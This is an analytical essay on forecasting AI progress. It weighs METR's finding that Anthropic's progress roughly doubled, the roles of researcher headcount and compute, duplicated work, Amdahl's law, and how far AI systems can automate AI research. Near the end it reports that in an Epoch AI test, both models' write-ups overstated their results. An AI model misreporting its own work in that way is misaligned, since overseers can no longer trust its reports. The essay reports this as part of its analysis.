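This supersedes a conclusion that many people had drawn from the public models, that progress had jumped only once. The podcast host Rob Wiblin said in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, recorded in July, that Anthropic's Mythos model had delivered six months of progress in three, after two years of very steady rises in the company's index. Its successor then seemed to return to the old pace. Wiblin thought Anthropic had most likely trained an unusually large model earlier than the trend implied. METR could also see models that Anthropic had not released, and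 Zvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that these are not consistent with a single jump, although the public models alone are.

METR's figure warrants caution. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. The index may also exaggerate the improvement, because it measures tasks that are easy to check. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful, saying it could help other AI developers, so readers have to trust METR's judgement.

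Faster progress on benchmarks doesn't necessarily mean more discoveries. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) looked for a change in the pace of public discoveries from around January 2026. People and AI systems were finding software vulnerabilities much faster and mathematical results somewhat faster, but the pace of optimizations hadn't changed dramatically. The mathematical finding was out of date by October, when AI solved hundreds of important problems.

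### Why the two trends don't settle the argument

The number of AI researchers and the pace of progress have both increased, but so have other things that might explain the faster progress. According to 80,000 Hours, the compute used to train leading models has grown more than fourfold a year. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure rose from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

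An invented company shows why this makes the effect of researchers so hard to measure. Its staff double every year, its compute quadruples, and its models gain 15 points a year on some index. Suppose each doubling of staff adds a points and each doubling of compute adds b. Compute doubles twice a year, so the record tells us only that

a + 2b = 15.

Every combination that satisfies the equation fits the past perfectly, but the combinations give very different forecasts.

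| Points per doubling of staff | Points per doubling of compute | Yearly gain if only staff keep growing | Yearly gain if only compute keeps growing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0 | 15 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| 0 | 7.5 | 0 | 15 |

To separate the effect of staff from the effect of compute, a forecaster needs data from a period when the two grew at different rates than before, or from companies that combined them in different proportions. Data from more years of the same growth wouldn't separate them.

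The speed-up in 2024 doesn't provide such a period, because several things changed at once. Epoch AI points out that within a few months companies began to train models more heavily by trial and reward, give them more compute to answer each question and have them write out their reasoning. Training by trial and reward used a tiny share of compute in 2024 and now uses more than half. While the share was small, companies could increase the compute for this training much faster than their total compute. They can't do that again, so part of the speed-up may have been a one-off gain.

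Alexander counts chain-of-thought reasoning as a breakthrough, so the speed-up may be a result of that breakthrough. We can't tell from it whether a smaller field would have found the same idea a few years later.

In its report on Anthropic, METR was confident that the doubling did not come from faster growth in training compute, and it attributed most of the doubling to the use of AI in research. If that is right, extra research work of some kind can speed up progress. But the extra work came from AI systems, and METR also thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025.

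### What steady progress with more staff would mean

In July, Wiblin cited Anthropic as evidence that extra researchers achieve surprisingly little. Its research team had grown from tens of people to thousands without radically speeding up its progress over the previous few years. METR later found a doubling, but that is small compared with workforce growth that may have been 10-fold or 100-fold, and METR credits most of the doubling to AI.

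One explanation is that researchers hardly matter because compute drives progress. The other is that they matter a great deal but the problems keep getting harder, so Anthropic needed thousands of people to maintain the pace it once achieved with dozens. If staff numbers stopped growing while compute kept growing, progress would continue at about the same pace under the first explanation and slow down under the second.

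A forecaster who prefers the second explanation can estimate how much harder the problems have become, but the answer depends on the measure of the workforce. 80,000 Hours estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result to about a third each year, which means that it halves about every seven and a half months. If that pace is steady, and only growth in the workforce has kept it steady, each halving takes more research than the last by

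- 7 percent, if the workforce grew like Davidson's count of papers
- 24 percent, if it grew like the count of machine learning papers
- about 40 to 55 percent, if it grew like OpenAI's staff.

If compute did most of the work, even the lowest of these figures is too high.

Wiblin also reports that an AI researcher told him some things that took a year of a machine learning PhD a decade ago would now take an afternoon, partly because of shared code. That is loosely a 365-fold gain in productivity. Yet Wiblin thinks progress stayed roughly constant over the decade, so the better tools only made up for harder problems.

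The example probably overstates the gain. Someone who repeats ten-year-old work already knows that it can be done and roughly how, and often uses software that other people built from the original result. The researcher also mentioned only some tasks. If researchers spend half their time on tasks that have not become faster, such as deciding what to try, even instant results on the other half would only double their output. Still, a gain much smaller than 365-fold would be enough to support Wiblin's point, because he is comparing it with no lasting acceleration.

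### Better agents without the missing ideas

In October 2025, many people in the industry thought AI agents would need a major new idea, such as continual learning, before they could do significant jobs. Two months later, after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, tens of thousands of programmers were giving agents substantial projects to complete on their own. As far as Wiblin could tell, researchers had made no progress on any of the supposed missing ideas in the meantime. Companies had used more data and compute, and the models had become less likely to make a mistake at each step.

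Small gains in reliability can have a large effect on long tasks. An agent that gets each step right 90 percent of the time has a 12 percent chance of completing 20 steps without a mistake. At 99 percent, the chance is 82 percent. Anyone who watched only the finished projects would see a sudden leap and might attribute it to a breakthrough, even though reliability had improved gradually.

This matters to forecasters who are waiting for a missing idea, because it casts doubt on which ideas are missing. It can change their forecast date more than a larger workforce would. If AGI needs one more breakthrough, of a kind that comes once a decade on average, the chance of AGI within three years is 26 percent. A workforce large enough to double that rate raises the chance to 45 percent. If the rate stays the same but the forecaster now sees a one-in-three chance that existing methods will reach AGI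 within three years without the breakthrough, the chance rises to 51 percent.

How far to go in that direction depends on whether other abilities will improve the way programming has. Wiblin describes how the company Andon Labs put an AI system in charge of a café in Stockholm. The system arranged electricity and broadband and managed two baristas, but it also ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen that couldn't cook them, and the café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months. Tasks like this provide little quick feedback, so it is harder to train models on them by trial and reward.

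Wiblin moved his AGI forecast about a year earlier over the first half of 2026. He still lists missing abilities, such as learning from few examples and original insight, among the main reasons AGI could take until the mid-2030s. The agents of late 2025 weaken the claim that useful agents need continual learning, but AGI may still require it.

### How long the workforce can keep growing

80,000 Hours expects new sources of progress to keep appearing as long as compute and research talent keep growing. By its count, a new source, such as reasoning models, has appeared every one or two years, and a more fundamental advance, such as the transformer, about once a decade. Because the expectation depends on growth, these intervals are not a forecast for a field of fixed size.

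Growth at the recent pace can't last long. If OpenAI's staff kept growing tenfold every four years, the company would have 30,000 employees in 2029, 300,000 in 2033 and three million in 2037. 80,000 Hours sees little to stop the research workforce from growing before 2030 but expects a slowdown in the early 2030s, unless AI systems can do the researchers' work by then.

The slowdown would greatly change the forecast of anyone who believes that workforce growth offsets rising difficulty. If difficulty doubles with each breakthrough and the workforce goes from doubling every two years to growing 10 percent a year, the wait between breakthroughs gradually lengthens from two years to about seven. This is why 80,000 Hours thinks the yearly chance of AGI will fall substantially if it hasn't arrived by about 2028 to 2032.

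A forecaster who thinks only compute matters should expect a slowdown at about the same time. AI chips already use about half of the most advanced manufacturing capacity, so their makers can't keep taking over phone production lines for much longer. AI compute now triples each year, but from 2029 a shortage of the machines that print chips could limit its growth to about 50 percent a year. 80,000 Hours estimates that progress which used to take two years would then take three to five, or five to seven if workforce growth also slowed dramatically. If compute and workforce growth slow together, it will be no easier to separate their effects in the early 2030s than in the early 2020s.

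## Does each new researcher add as much as the earlier ones?

Headcount growth overstates the growth in research effort if newcomers contribute less than earlier researchers. A commenter on Ryan Greenblatt's November 2025 post tried to account for this. The commenter assumed that Greenblatt's rate of roughly one major breakthrough a decade was what the annual research hours of 2010 to 2020 produced. The commenter reasoned that the rate should be higher now because more people work on machine learning, but expected many of the newcomers to be less inspired and less experienced, to repeat existing work more often, and to design experiments less well.

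The commenter subtracted something for that and added some for help from AI tools. If the rate improved gradually over the next five years, the next breakthrough should arrive in four to six years instead of eight to 12. The comment doesn't show a calculation, though its figures imply one.

### What a halved wait implies

If the next breakthrough takes as much work as the last, effective research effort has to average twice its 2010–2020 level to halve the wait. Headcount has probably more than doubled. A field that grows 11 percent a year, Tom Davidson's 2021 figure, is 2.8 times as large after ten years, so it has 1.8 newcomers for every earlier researcher. To double the effort, each newcomer has to add about half as much as an earlier researcher.

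With faster growth, each newcomer counts for less. The last column of the table assumes that AI tools raise everyone's output by an illustrative 25 percent. Human effort then has to rise 1.6-fold instead of twofold, so each newcomer must count for even less.

| Growth of the workforce | Size after ten years | Worth of a newcomer, without AI help | Worth of a newcomer, with AI help |
|---|---|---|---|
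| 11% a year | 2.8 times | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| 21% a year | 6.7 times | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| Doubling every two years | 32 times | 0.03 | 0.02 |

The first row describes a plausible difference between a veteran and a recruit. Inexperience alone can't easily explain the last row, which matches the growth in machine learning papers. Either the field has grown more slowly than its paper count, something else is holding newcomers back, or four to six years is too long.

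The estimate also assumes that the next idea is no harder to find than the last. If the next idea takes twice as much work, halving the wait requires four times the effort. With 11 percent growth and no AI help, each newcomer would then have to contribute as much as 1.6 earlier researchers.

The commenter's reason for thinking ideas would stay easy to find starts with the human brain, which learns from far fewer examples than current AI systems and uses far less energy. Evolution found the brain's methods by something close to a random search that stops at whatever works, so it probably missed many other good methods. People search deliberately and should find some of them. This argument supports the existence of solutions, but it doesn't show how many attempts would fail between one solution and the next, and evolution had hundreds of millions of years to search.

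### Are newcomers less able?

Inexperience justifies a further discount only if the field is growing faster than it used to. In a field that grows by 21 percent a year and that nobody leaves, about 61 percent of researchers have less than five years' experience. At 11 percent growth, the share is 41 percent. These shares stay the same as long as the growth rate does. If the field grew as fast in the 2010s as it does now, the share of novices was the same then, and Greenblatt's rate of one breakthrough a decade already reflects their inexperience.

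A decline in talent would be different, because it could continue as the field kept hiring. In *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, Steve Newman worries that AI companies will run out of scientists and engineers to hire from other fields. This matters because those recruits were new to AI but had research experience.

Bloom and colleagues measured research effort on computer chips with a method that gives better-paid researchers more weight. By that measure, if AI companies outbid other employers for the best researchers, effective effort could grow faster than headcount. But pay also rises when many companies compete for a few researchers, and that doesn't make those researchers more productive.

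### Duplicated work

Even equally able researchers add less in a crowded field if they repeat one another's work. Charles Jones allowed for this in the fuller version of his equation, which replaces the number of researchers L with L^λ. The exponent λ (lambda) usually lies between 0 and 1. If λ is 1, nobody duplicates anything, and ten times as many researchers do ten times as much useful work. If it is 0.5, they do 3.2 times as much, and a hundred times as many do ten times as much. Each additional researcher adds λ times the field's current average output per researcher, so at 0.5 a newcomer adds half that average.

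The commenter's doubling of effort can also be read this way. If AI tools contributed nothing and duplication were the only thing slowing progress, λ would be 0.66 with 11 percent growth, 0.36 with 21 percent growth, and 0.2 for a field that doubles every two years.

Published models differ widely on the exponent λ. Bloom and colleagues multiply research productivity by the number of researchers, which implies a λ of 1. Davidson's compromise definition of a trial uses the logarithm of the workforce, which gives a λ of about 0.12 for a field growing from 1,000 to 10,000 researchers. Both values are modelling choices rather than measurements, and Davidson's also has to account for problems getting harder.

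The historical record can't easily settle the matter. In a field that grows steadily, Jones's fuller equation gives

(1 − φ) ÷ λ = growth of research effort ÷ growth of technology,

where φ is the effect of existing knowledge on new research. For chips, the right-hand side is about 0.19. That fits a φ of about 0.8 with no duplication, and it fits a φ of about 0.9 with a λ of 0.5. The chip record alone can't distinguish a field whose problems get harder from one whose researchers get in each other's way.

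Both explanations predict the same constant wait if the workforce keeps growing at its old pace, but their predictions differ if it changes size abruptly. If a field suddenly doubles and then stops growing, a ten-year wait falls to five years when λ is 1 but only to about seven when λ is 0.5.

A hypothetical example shows why λ may not stay constant. Suppose there are 1,000 promising ideas, and each researcher independently picks one at random. A hundred researchers will try about 95 different ideas, 1,000 will try about 632, and 10,000 will try practically all of them. The first tenfold increase in researchers multiplies the number of ideas tried by 6.6, and the second by only 1.6.

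Researchers read one another's papers, which reduces duplication. But AI companies keep much of their work secret, so several may run the same failed experiment. Some repetition is useful, though, because an idea that fails for one team may succeed for another.

Crowding may also make new ideas harder to recognize. Physics Today's *It's all too much* (2021) describes an analysis of publication data from ten broad fields by Johan Chu and James Evans, who found that researchers have more trouble recognizing innovative work as the number of papers in their field rises. They suggest that people who face too many papers compare each one with the existing paradigm instead of judging it on its merits. New ideas also have to compete with many others for attention. If that is right, extra researchers can reduce the value of what their colleagues have already found.

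Benchmarks give AI research some protection against overlooking good ideas, because a method that clearly beats its rivals on one is hard to ignore. But a new approach often starts out worse than a mature one, so a researcher who judged it by its first scores would probably pass over it.

### Where the newcomers are looking

In the search example, duplication gets much worse if researchers share the same tastes. Ten thousand people who all choose among the 100 most fashionable ideas will never try the other 900. *How AI could slow scientific progress* gives the example of geologists before plate tectonics, who thought that the cooling of the Earth had produced its mountains and tried to work out how. More papers of that kind would not have brought the progress that plate tectonics did.

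Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who writes about existential risk from AI, thinks something similar is true of AI research. He defines AGI as a system that can change the world the way humanity does, by learning how to work things out and using the results to build powerful things. In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, he argued that the first AGI would combine a set of significant ideas about intelligence. His examples include universal computation and gradient descent, the standard way to adjust a neural network to reduce its errors.

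He was responding to Carl Shulman, who studies the future of AI. Shulman had argued that AI developers were increasing compute four times as fast as they had for most of the field's history. In his view, each year of this faster growth covered more of the range of input that AGI might need, and was therefore more likely to produce AGI.

Benson-Tilsen accepted the logic but said it holds only if developers are increasing every input AGI needs. He thought one of those inputs was outstanding thinkers working on the nature of intelligence, and their number had risen only somewhat. In his view, many new AI researchers think alike and concentrate on scaling up, applying or varying existing ideas. He also argued that adding people can barely speed up a series of insights when each depends on the one before.

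The search for alternatives might have grown much less than the field as a whole. Suppose a field had 10,000 researchers in 2015, half of them working on alternatives to the approach that later won, and that by 2025 only a tenth were. If the field grew 6.7-fold in those years, the number working on alternatives rose from 5,000 to 6,700. If it grew 2.8-fold, the number fell to 2,800. In the second case, a forecaster who used total headcount would expect a much shorter wait for an alternative, even though fewer people were looking for one.

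Nobody has published a count of the people who are looking. Brand's finding that AI papers have become more alike suggests that the share has fallen. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Steven Byrnes (2025) estimated that more than 95 percent of people working on AI safety and governance focus on language models. He expects superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, to come from a different kind of system that works more like the brain. He wrote that many people in the language-model group would agree that AI methods might change, but that they answer other questions about the future as if those methods will stay the same. His estimate covers people who study the risks of AI, and the share could be different among those who build it.

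The argument about chains of insights applies whatever people work on. Suppose a breakthrough takes ten years, and four of those are spent waiting for someone to understand one result well enough to see the next question. If extra researchers can shorten only the other six years, twice as many researchers would cut the total to seven years and ten times as many would cut it to 4.6, but no number of them could bring it below four.

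Benson-Tilsen suggested a forecast combining both points. It would start with Erlang distributions, which describe the wait for several random events in a row, and stretch them according to how many people do original AI research over time. He didn't know how many people would be doing such research in 15 years and regarded that as largely a social question. His rough guesses were a 3 to 10 percent chance of AGI within about 10 to 15 years and a median date around 2075.

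### Could companies change direction quickly?

Scott Alexander replies to this kind of argument on Astral Codex Ten that companies can expand the search as soon as they want to. If larger language models stopped bringing better results, he expects a few months of confusion while the leading companies looked through the proposals they already have for new paradigms and tried them out. He thinks progress would then resume from where it had stopped.

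If half of the 67,000 researchers in the invented field worked on alternatives, the number doing so would rise from 6,700 to 33,500. A 20-year wait for a new paradigm would then fall to four years without duplication, or to about nine with a λ of 0.5. Either way, the wait would be much shorter but would still last years.

Alexander's timing makes more sense if the right idea already exists and only needs a test at scale, because teams can test many proposals at once and money speeds up the testing. If nobody has had the idea yet, the new researchers have to invent it, and Benson-Tilsen's objections apply to them as much as to anyone else.

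Benson-Tilsen debated the issue with Abram Demski, another researcher concerned with AI risk, in a 2025 dialogue, *Do confident short timelines make sense?* As Benson-Tilsen understood him, Demski thought there was about a 50 percent chance of a rapidly self-improving general intelligence by 2029. Demski said his median forecast was decades away after he talked with Benson-Tilsen, but less than ten years away after he talked with people who expected AGI soon.

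Demski's main evidence was that AI companies had already changed direction twice in about four years. A model that only imitates human text can't do much better than the people who wrote it. In 2022, OpenAI added training on people's judgements of its models' answers, which raised the limit to roughly what people can recognize as good. In 2024, it began rewarding models for reasoning that led to answers a computer could check, which raised the limit again. The second change persuaded him that the leading companies weren't too attached to one approach to innovate when it stopped producing gains.

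These examples show that companies can change how they train a model, but in both cases they kept the transformer and most of what they had built around it. A replacement for deep learning would make much of their software and expertise less useful, so two changes in four years is a poor estimate of how often they could make a change that large.

Demski also cited the BabyLM Challenge, in which researchers train language models on about as much text as a person encounters. By changing the design and training on the same text repeatedly, researchers got some transformer models to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. Demski had thought a basic flaw made language models need so much data, but this result changed his mind. A company that ran short of data could adopt such methods, which supports Alexander's belief that useful alternatives are already available. But nobody had shown that these methods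 would work as well for much larger models.

Much of the disagreement depends on whether AI lacks many small things or one big one. At an earlier debate between Demski and Benson-Tilsen, someone compared Demski's position to whack-a-mole. Benson-Tilsen could name a weakness and Demski could suggest a fix, but there would always be other weaknesses that nobody had named. Demski replied that AI developers can keep going as long as they like, because they can try again after a failed attempt. More researchers would help a great deal if the weaknesses are separate, since different teams can work on them at the same time, but much less if they all come from one missing idea.

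Benson-Tilsen believed the second. He thought a strong mind requires many ideas about how to learn, which evolution found through a very rich search over a very long time. He thought people had found only a few, and he didn't see why success on familiar tasks should lead to success on new ones. The commenter who expected good learning methods to be plentiful drew the opposite lesson from evolution, emphasising how crude its search was rather than how long and broad. Their disagreement depends on how common good methods are, which neither of them knows.

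Some of their evidence is out of date. Both men agreed that language models did poorly on novel problems, and Demski reported that the models usually made a basic error when they tried to prove new theorems. AI systems have since solved open problems in mathematics. This weakens the case that creative work needs a different kind of system, at least where a computer can check the answer. If language models can reach AGI, it was efficient for the new researchers to concentrate on them.

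### Compute and judgement

Researchers who look in the right place may still lack the chips to test their ideas. The commenter under Newman's post who called compute and senior judgement the scarce inputs argued that more staff would add little. Methods that work on small models often fail on large ones, and some that work on large models do nothing for small ones. Small experiments are therefore an unreliable guide, and large ones need compute that companies already use day and night. The commenter cited Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, as saying that 95 percent of progress comes from the ability to run big experiments quickly.

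A successful method also has to fit with the others in the system. One improvement may need a model's internal data in a particular form, while another saves time by keeping it in a different one. Someone has to drop one or find a clever way to combine them, and only a few senior people know the whole system well enough to do this. On this view, additional researchers mostly add to the ideas waiting for those people's attention.

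Another commenter disagreed, having mostly heard from people with relevant experience that many researchers have good judgement and that fast execution matters about as much or more. AI companies seemed to want good engineers about as much as research scientists. Engineers can also make experiments use less compute, so a company short of chips may benefit from more staff.

This second commenter still saw a limit on what researchers could contribute. They attributed about two-fifths of past progress in language models to higher spending on training, one-fifth to better hardware and two-fifths to better algorithms. If those shares are right, doubling the pace of algorithmic progress alone would speed up overall progress by about 40 percent. But these are shares of progress along the existing trend, so they are of little use for judging the search for a new paradigm.

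Newman, who posts on the forum as snewman, leaned towards the view that judgement is scarce. In 35 years as a software engineer, he often found that managing a junior colleague took more work than doing the job himself. These colleagues were competent but didn't understand the situation well enough to make good choices, and he couldn't easily pass that understanding on. He doubted that any team he led alone was more than about five times as productive as he was by himself, even when many members were senior.

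Such a team would have a λ of about 0.7 with ten people and about 0.5 with 25. These figures are probably too low for the whole field, because Newman compared the teams with their leader rather than with an average member. Separate teams also need less coordination than one large team. Newman had never worked in an AI laboratory and thought research there might be different. His teams wrote software that a company would have to maintain for years, so a mediocre contribution could do lasting harm, whereas code for an experiment only has to show whether an idea works.

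Tamay Besiroglu, who studies trends in AI, offers broader evidence that compute matters. In a post that Farah quotes, he points out that software has improved at about the same rate as hardware has grown, both before and after deep learning and in other areas of computing. He takes this as a sign that the two are complements, so more of one is of little use without more of the other. If each experiment needs one researcher and one block of chips, a company with 1,000 researchers and 500 blocks can run only 500 experiments, and hiring another 1,000 people won't change that.

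The two rates could also match because a growing industry spends more on staff and chips at the same time, even if researchers don't need the extra compute. And if researchers and compute are complements, that can favour hiring as well as discourage it. If compute grows faster than the workforce, as it recently has in AI, a company that was short of chips may eventually become short of people who can use them well.

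### The odds if language models fall short

Two commenters on Byrnes's essay tried to estimate the probability of a new paradigm. One argued that the success of language models was the only reason to expect AGI soon. If the models stopped improving, this commenter saw no compelling reason to expect something much better within five or ten years. Neuroscience is an old field that still hasn't found the brain's basic method of learning, if there is one.

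The other replied that cheaper compute was a reason in itself. A training run using roughly as much computation as a human brain performs in a lifetime, about 3 × 10²³ arithmetic operations, cost around $200,000 in mid-2025 and would probably cost about $30,000 five years later. A laboratory with $10 million for unusual ideas could afford 50 such runs at the 2025 price and more than 300 at the later one. Companies would also invest much more in AI research. This commenter thought these reasons alone should not raise the chance of AGI within ten years above about 25 percent.

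The sceptic asked why the relevant amount of computation should be that of one human lifetime rather than the much larger amount that evolution used. The other commenter gave some weight to both, but less to evolution, which they considered extremely inefficient. The sceptic pointed out that evolution had also had far more data, and worried that people kept expecting AGI within a decade out of habit, whatever happened to language models. When the other commenter put the chance at about 20 percent if current progress stalled, the sceptic was no longer sure they disagreed.

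A third participant doubted that cheap runs would reveal much. Some designs are better only above a certain size. In image recognition, for example, transformers beat the older type of network only on sufficiently hard tasks. Someone with one or two chips might try the right idea and see no advantage. If that is common, cheap compute helps large companies more than the independent researchers who are most likely to try something unusual.

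Greenblatt's rate of one breakthrough a decade gives a 63 percent chance of at least one in ten years and a 26 percent chance of at least two. The 20 to 25 percent range is low compared with the first figure but close to the second, which applies if AGI needs two such breakthroughs. Doubling effective research effort would raise the chance of getting both within ten years to 59 percent, if they were no harder to find. But with a λ of 0.5, doubling effective effort would take four times as many people, all working on the missing ideas.

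The commenter who gave the 20 percent figure said it would depend on how progress stalled. If language models stopped improving while investors kept paying, companies would have the staff and chips to try alternatives, as Alexander expects. If investors lost confidence in AI as a whole, many of the new researchers would leave, and the rest would have less compute for their experiments.

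## Do AI systems that do research count as more researchers?

By 2026, AI systems were writing most of the code at leading AI companies and running many of their experiments, so a forecaster who counts only people leaves out much of the research effort. But these systems are far better at carrying out research than at deciding what to investigate. They have added a great deal of effort to improving existing methods but much less, so far, to searching for new ones.

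### How AI labour could outgrow hiring

Scott Alexander expects AI systems to speed up the search for the next breakthrough, and many forecasters agree. People take years to become good researchers, but once a company has an AI system that can do the same work, it can run as many copies as its chips allow.

Tom Davidson has studied this possibility since he published his 2021 model. In Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, he suggests that fewer than a hundred top researchers may drive today's biggest AI innovations. A company whose AI systems matched them could run thousands or millions of copies. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (February 2026) predicted that each leading company's effective workforce would grow from a few thousand to tens of thousands within a year or two, and then to hundreds of thousands.

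In August, OpenAI used 3.1 days of agent time for each day of human work, which gives a rough check on that prediction. If its research organisation had 3,000 people, they would have had the equivalent of about 9,000 full-time agents. No company could add that many workers in a few months by hiring, but an hour of agent time can be worth much more or much less than an hour of a person's time.

The best-known comparison of the two growth rates is in Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They estimated that AI research effort was growing 25-fold a year, based on growth in compute for training and for running AI systems, and on improvements in algorithms. The number of human researchers was growing by about 4 percent a year. They concluded that AI effort was growing more than 500 times as fast, so total research effort would surge once AI effort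 rivalled human effort.

The comparison has a serious flaw. The AI figure includes better algorithms and more compute, while the human figure counts only people, even though human researchers also get more compute and better tools each year. The AI figure also may not last. If algorithms improve more slowly, companies will probably invest less in compute, so all three sources of growth could slow together.

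The ratio would also fall from 500 to about 80 if it were measured in doubling times. An effort that grows 25-fold a year doubles every 2.6 months, while one that grows 4 percent a year doubles every 18 years.

Even so, with growth of that kind, AI research could suddenly overtake human research. Suppose AI systems do a thousandth as much research as people do today. If their research grew 25-fold a year, they would do 2.5 percent as much after one year, 63 percent after two and almost 16 times as much after three. A forecaster who looked only at the first year would see almost no effect. But the calculation assumes that AI systems can do every part of the work.

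### Why faster engineering is not equally faster research

In his Redwood Research post, Ryan Greenblatt estimates that engineers working ten times as fast might make AI progress only about 70 percent faster, mainly because engineering is just one part of research.

Take a project that lasts ten months. Engineers spend five of those months writing code and setting up experiments, and the other five go to choosing what to try, waiting for results and working out what they mean. If AI makes the engineering ten times as fast, it takes half a month instead of five, and the project takes five and a half months. The project is 1.8 times as fast, and no improvement in engineering alone could make it more than twice as fast. In general,

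overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − s + s ÷ x),

where s is the share of the time that AI affects and x is how much faster that share becomes. This is Amdahl's law, a rule that computer designers use to work out how much a faster component will help.

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | That share becomes 2 times as fast | 10 times | 100 times | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
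| 80% | 1.7 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 1.9 | 6.9 | 17 | 20 |

Greenblatt's estimate also reflects that AI progress comes partly from larger amounts of compute, which faster engineers don't supply. Suppose engineering takes 60 percent of research time, and research produces 60 percent of progress, with compute producing the rest. Engineers who work ten times as fast would make research 2.2 times as fast and overall progress 1.7 times as fast, which matches his figure. These shares are only an illustration of how a very large speedup in engineering can produce a much smaller one in overall progress.

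Anthropic has met the same limit in practice. In June 2026, its *When AI builds itself* reported that staff had begun to produce code faster than people could review it, and that they had far more ideas and tools than they could pursue.

The formula can understate the gain because it assumes that people keep doing the same tasks. When experiments become easy to run, a researcher can test ten ideas instead of spending a week choosing one. Fast engineering then replaces some of the judgement that would otherwise hold research back. *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, by Rodriguez, reports that a researcher at Anthropic told METR that the company had found some very promising directions only by working this way. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves.)

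### How much faster the researchers have become

By May 2026, Claude, Anthropic's AI model, had written more than 80 percent of the code the company added to its main codebase. Before February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer added eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic thinks the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the true productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its value.

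Eight times as much code leads to less than eight times as many research projects, because people use more code per project when it is easier to produce. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried several standard economic models, and all of them implied at least a doubling of each researcher's output. He assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues disagreed with his conclusion.

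Researchers' own estimates are higher. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 members of its research teams, and the median respondent said they produced about four times as much as they would have without AI. According to The Indian Express, by the autumn staff who used the company's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive on average. People often overestimate how much AI helps them, and Anthropic thought the true gain in March was somewhat below fourfold. Greenblatt (2026), in *My picture of the present in AI*, estimated that AI made research engineering at Anthropic and OpenAI only about 1.6 times as fast in spring 2026.

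METR's investigation of Anthropic, which found that the pace of progress had roughly doubled, provides a check on these numbers. Rodriguez reports that METR credited about 80 percent of the speed-up to AI, which implies that AI alone made progress about 1.8 times as fast. The example above gives 1.7 if engineers were 12 times as fast, and 1.5 if they were only four times as fast.

So METR's result doesn't refute Greenblatt's view that large gains in engineering bring much smaller gains in progress. He may have been wrong only about how soon the large gains would come. According to Zvi, Greenblatt had expected progress in 2026 to be only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast as before. After METR published its findings, Greenblatt said he had been seriously wrong.

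The philosopher Toby Ord has challenged the doubling itself. He attributes part of it, much as Rob Wiblin did, to a one-off gain from Mythos's unusually large training run. After allowing for that, he finds that public test scores improved about 1.4 times as fast. Buck Shlegeris, another AI safety researcher, replies that METR relied mainly on other evidence. Most of it is unpublished, so outsiders can't easily judge who is right.

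Most of AI's help with research has come from systems working with people. At the beginning of 2026, Claude did almost none of Anthropic's research from start to finish. By August it did about a quarter, still under human supervision. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said METR had concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

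A breakthrough-driven forecast depends on which kind of progress AI speeds up. If a forecaster expects one breakthrough a decade and AI makes the search for it 1.8 times as fast, the chance of finding it within three years rises from 26 to 42 percent, but that chance doesn't change if AI speeds up only the refinement of existing methods. METR measured improvement on well-specified tasks, and its results don't distinguish between these two kinds of progress.

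### What AI systems can do without help

AI systems do best when people give them a fixed target. Each time Anthropic releases a model, it asks the model to speed up code that trains a small AI system. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average. By April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

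Anthropic also gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, whether a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. The score was how much of the gap they closed between the weak model's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 percent of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97 percent in a combined 800 hours, for about $18,000. They devised all the experiments themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' method didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

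In another study by Anthropic, AI systems looked for ways to correct ten kinds of misbehaviour in AI models. Their best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large as the one the systems had practised on. Giving the systems human ideas to start from didn't improve the results. The study is good evidence that AI systems can find useful methods, at least when a benchmark shows them which ones work.

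AI systems are less reliable at judging what to do next. Anthropic reviewed real research sessions from early 2026 and picked 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unproductive direction. It showed its models only the work up to that point and asked each for a next step. Another copy of Claude, which was shown how the session ended, judged whether the model's suggestion was better than the researcher's. The suggestion from Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, was judged better 51 percent of the time, and the one from Mythos Preview 64 percent of the time.

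But the researcher had chosen poorly at all of these moments. When Anthropic repeated the test with 127 moments at which the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions won only about 20 percent of the time. If both figures apply generally, a model would beat the researcher more than half the time only if the researcher chose badly at more than two-thirds of such moments. A model with this record is useful for a second opinion, but a company that let it make every decision would probably do worse.

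In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI tested more directly whether AI systems could find a new way to train AI. It gave two models thousands of dollars to spend on experiments and asked them to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had never seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Both models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models did better but still didn't fully solve the task, even though they already knew about the human method.

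This test is the most relevant one for a forecast that depends on breakthroughs, though it covers only one method. It is also demanding, because a model could fail to match that method and still discover something else of value. The company Prime Intellect found a similar weakness when it had agents without internet access compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The stronger models made real gains, but all their winning methods resembled existing ones.

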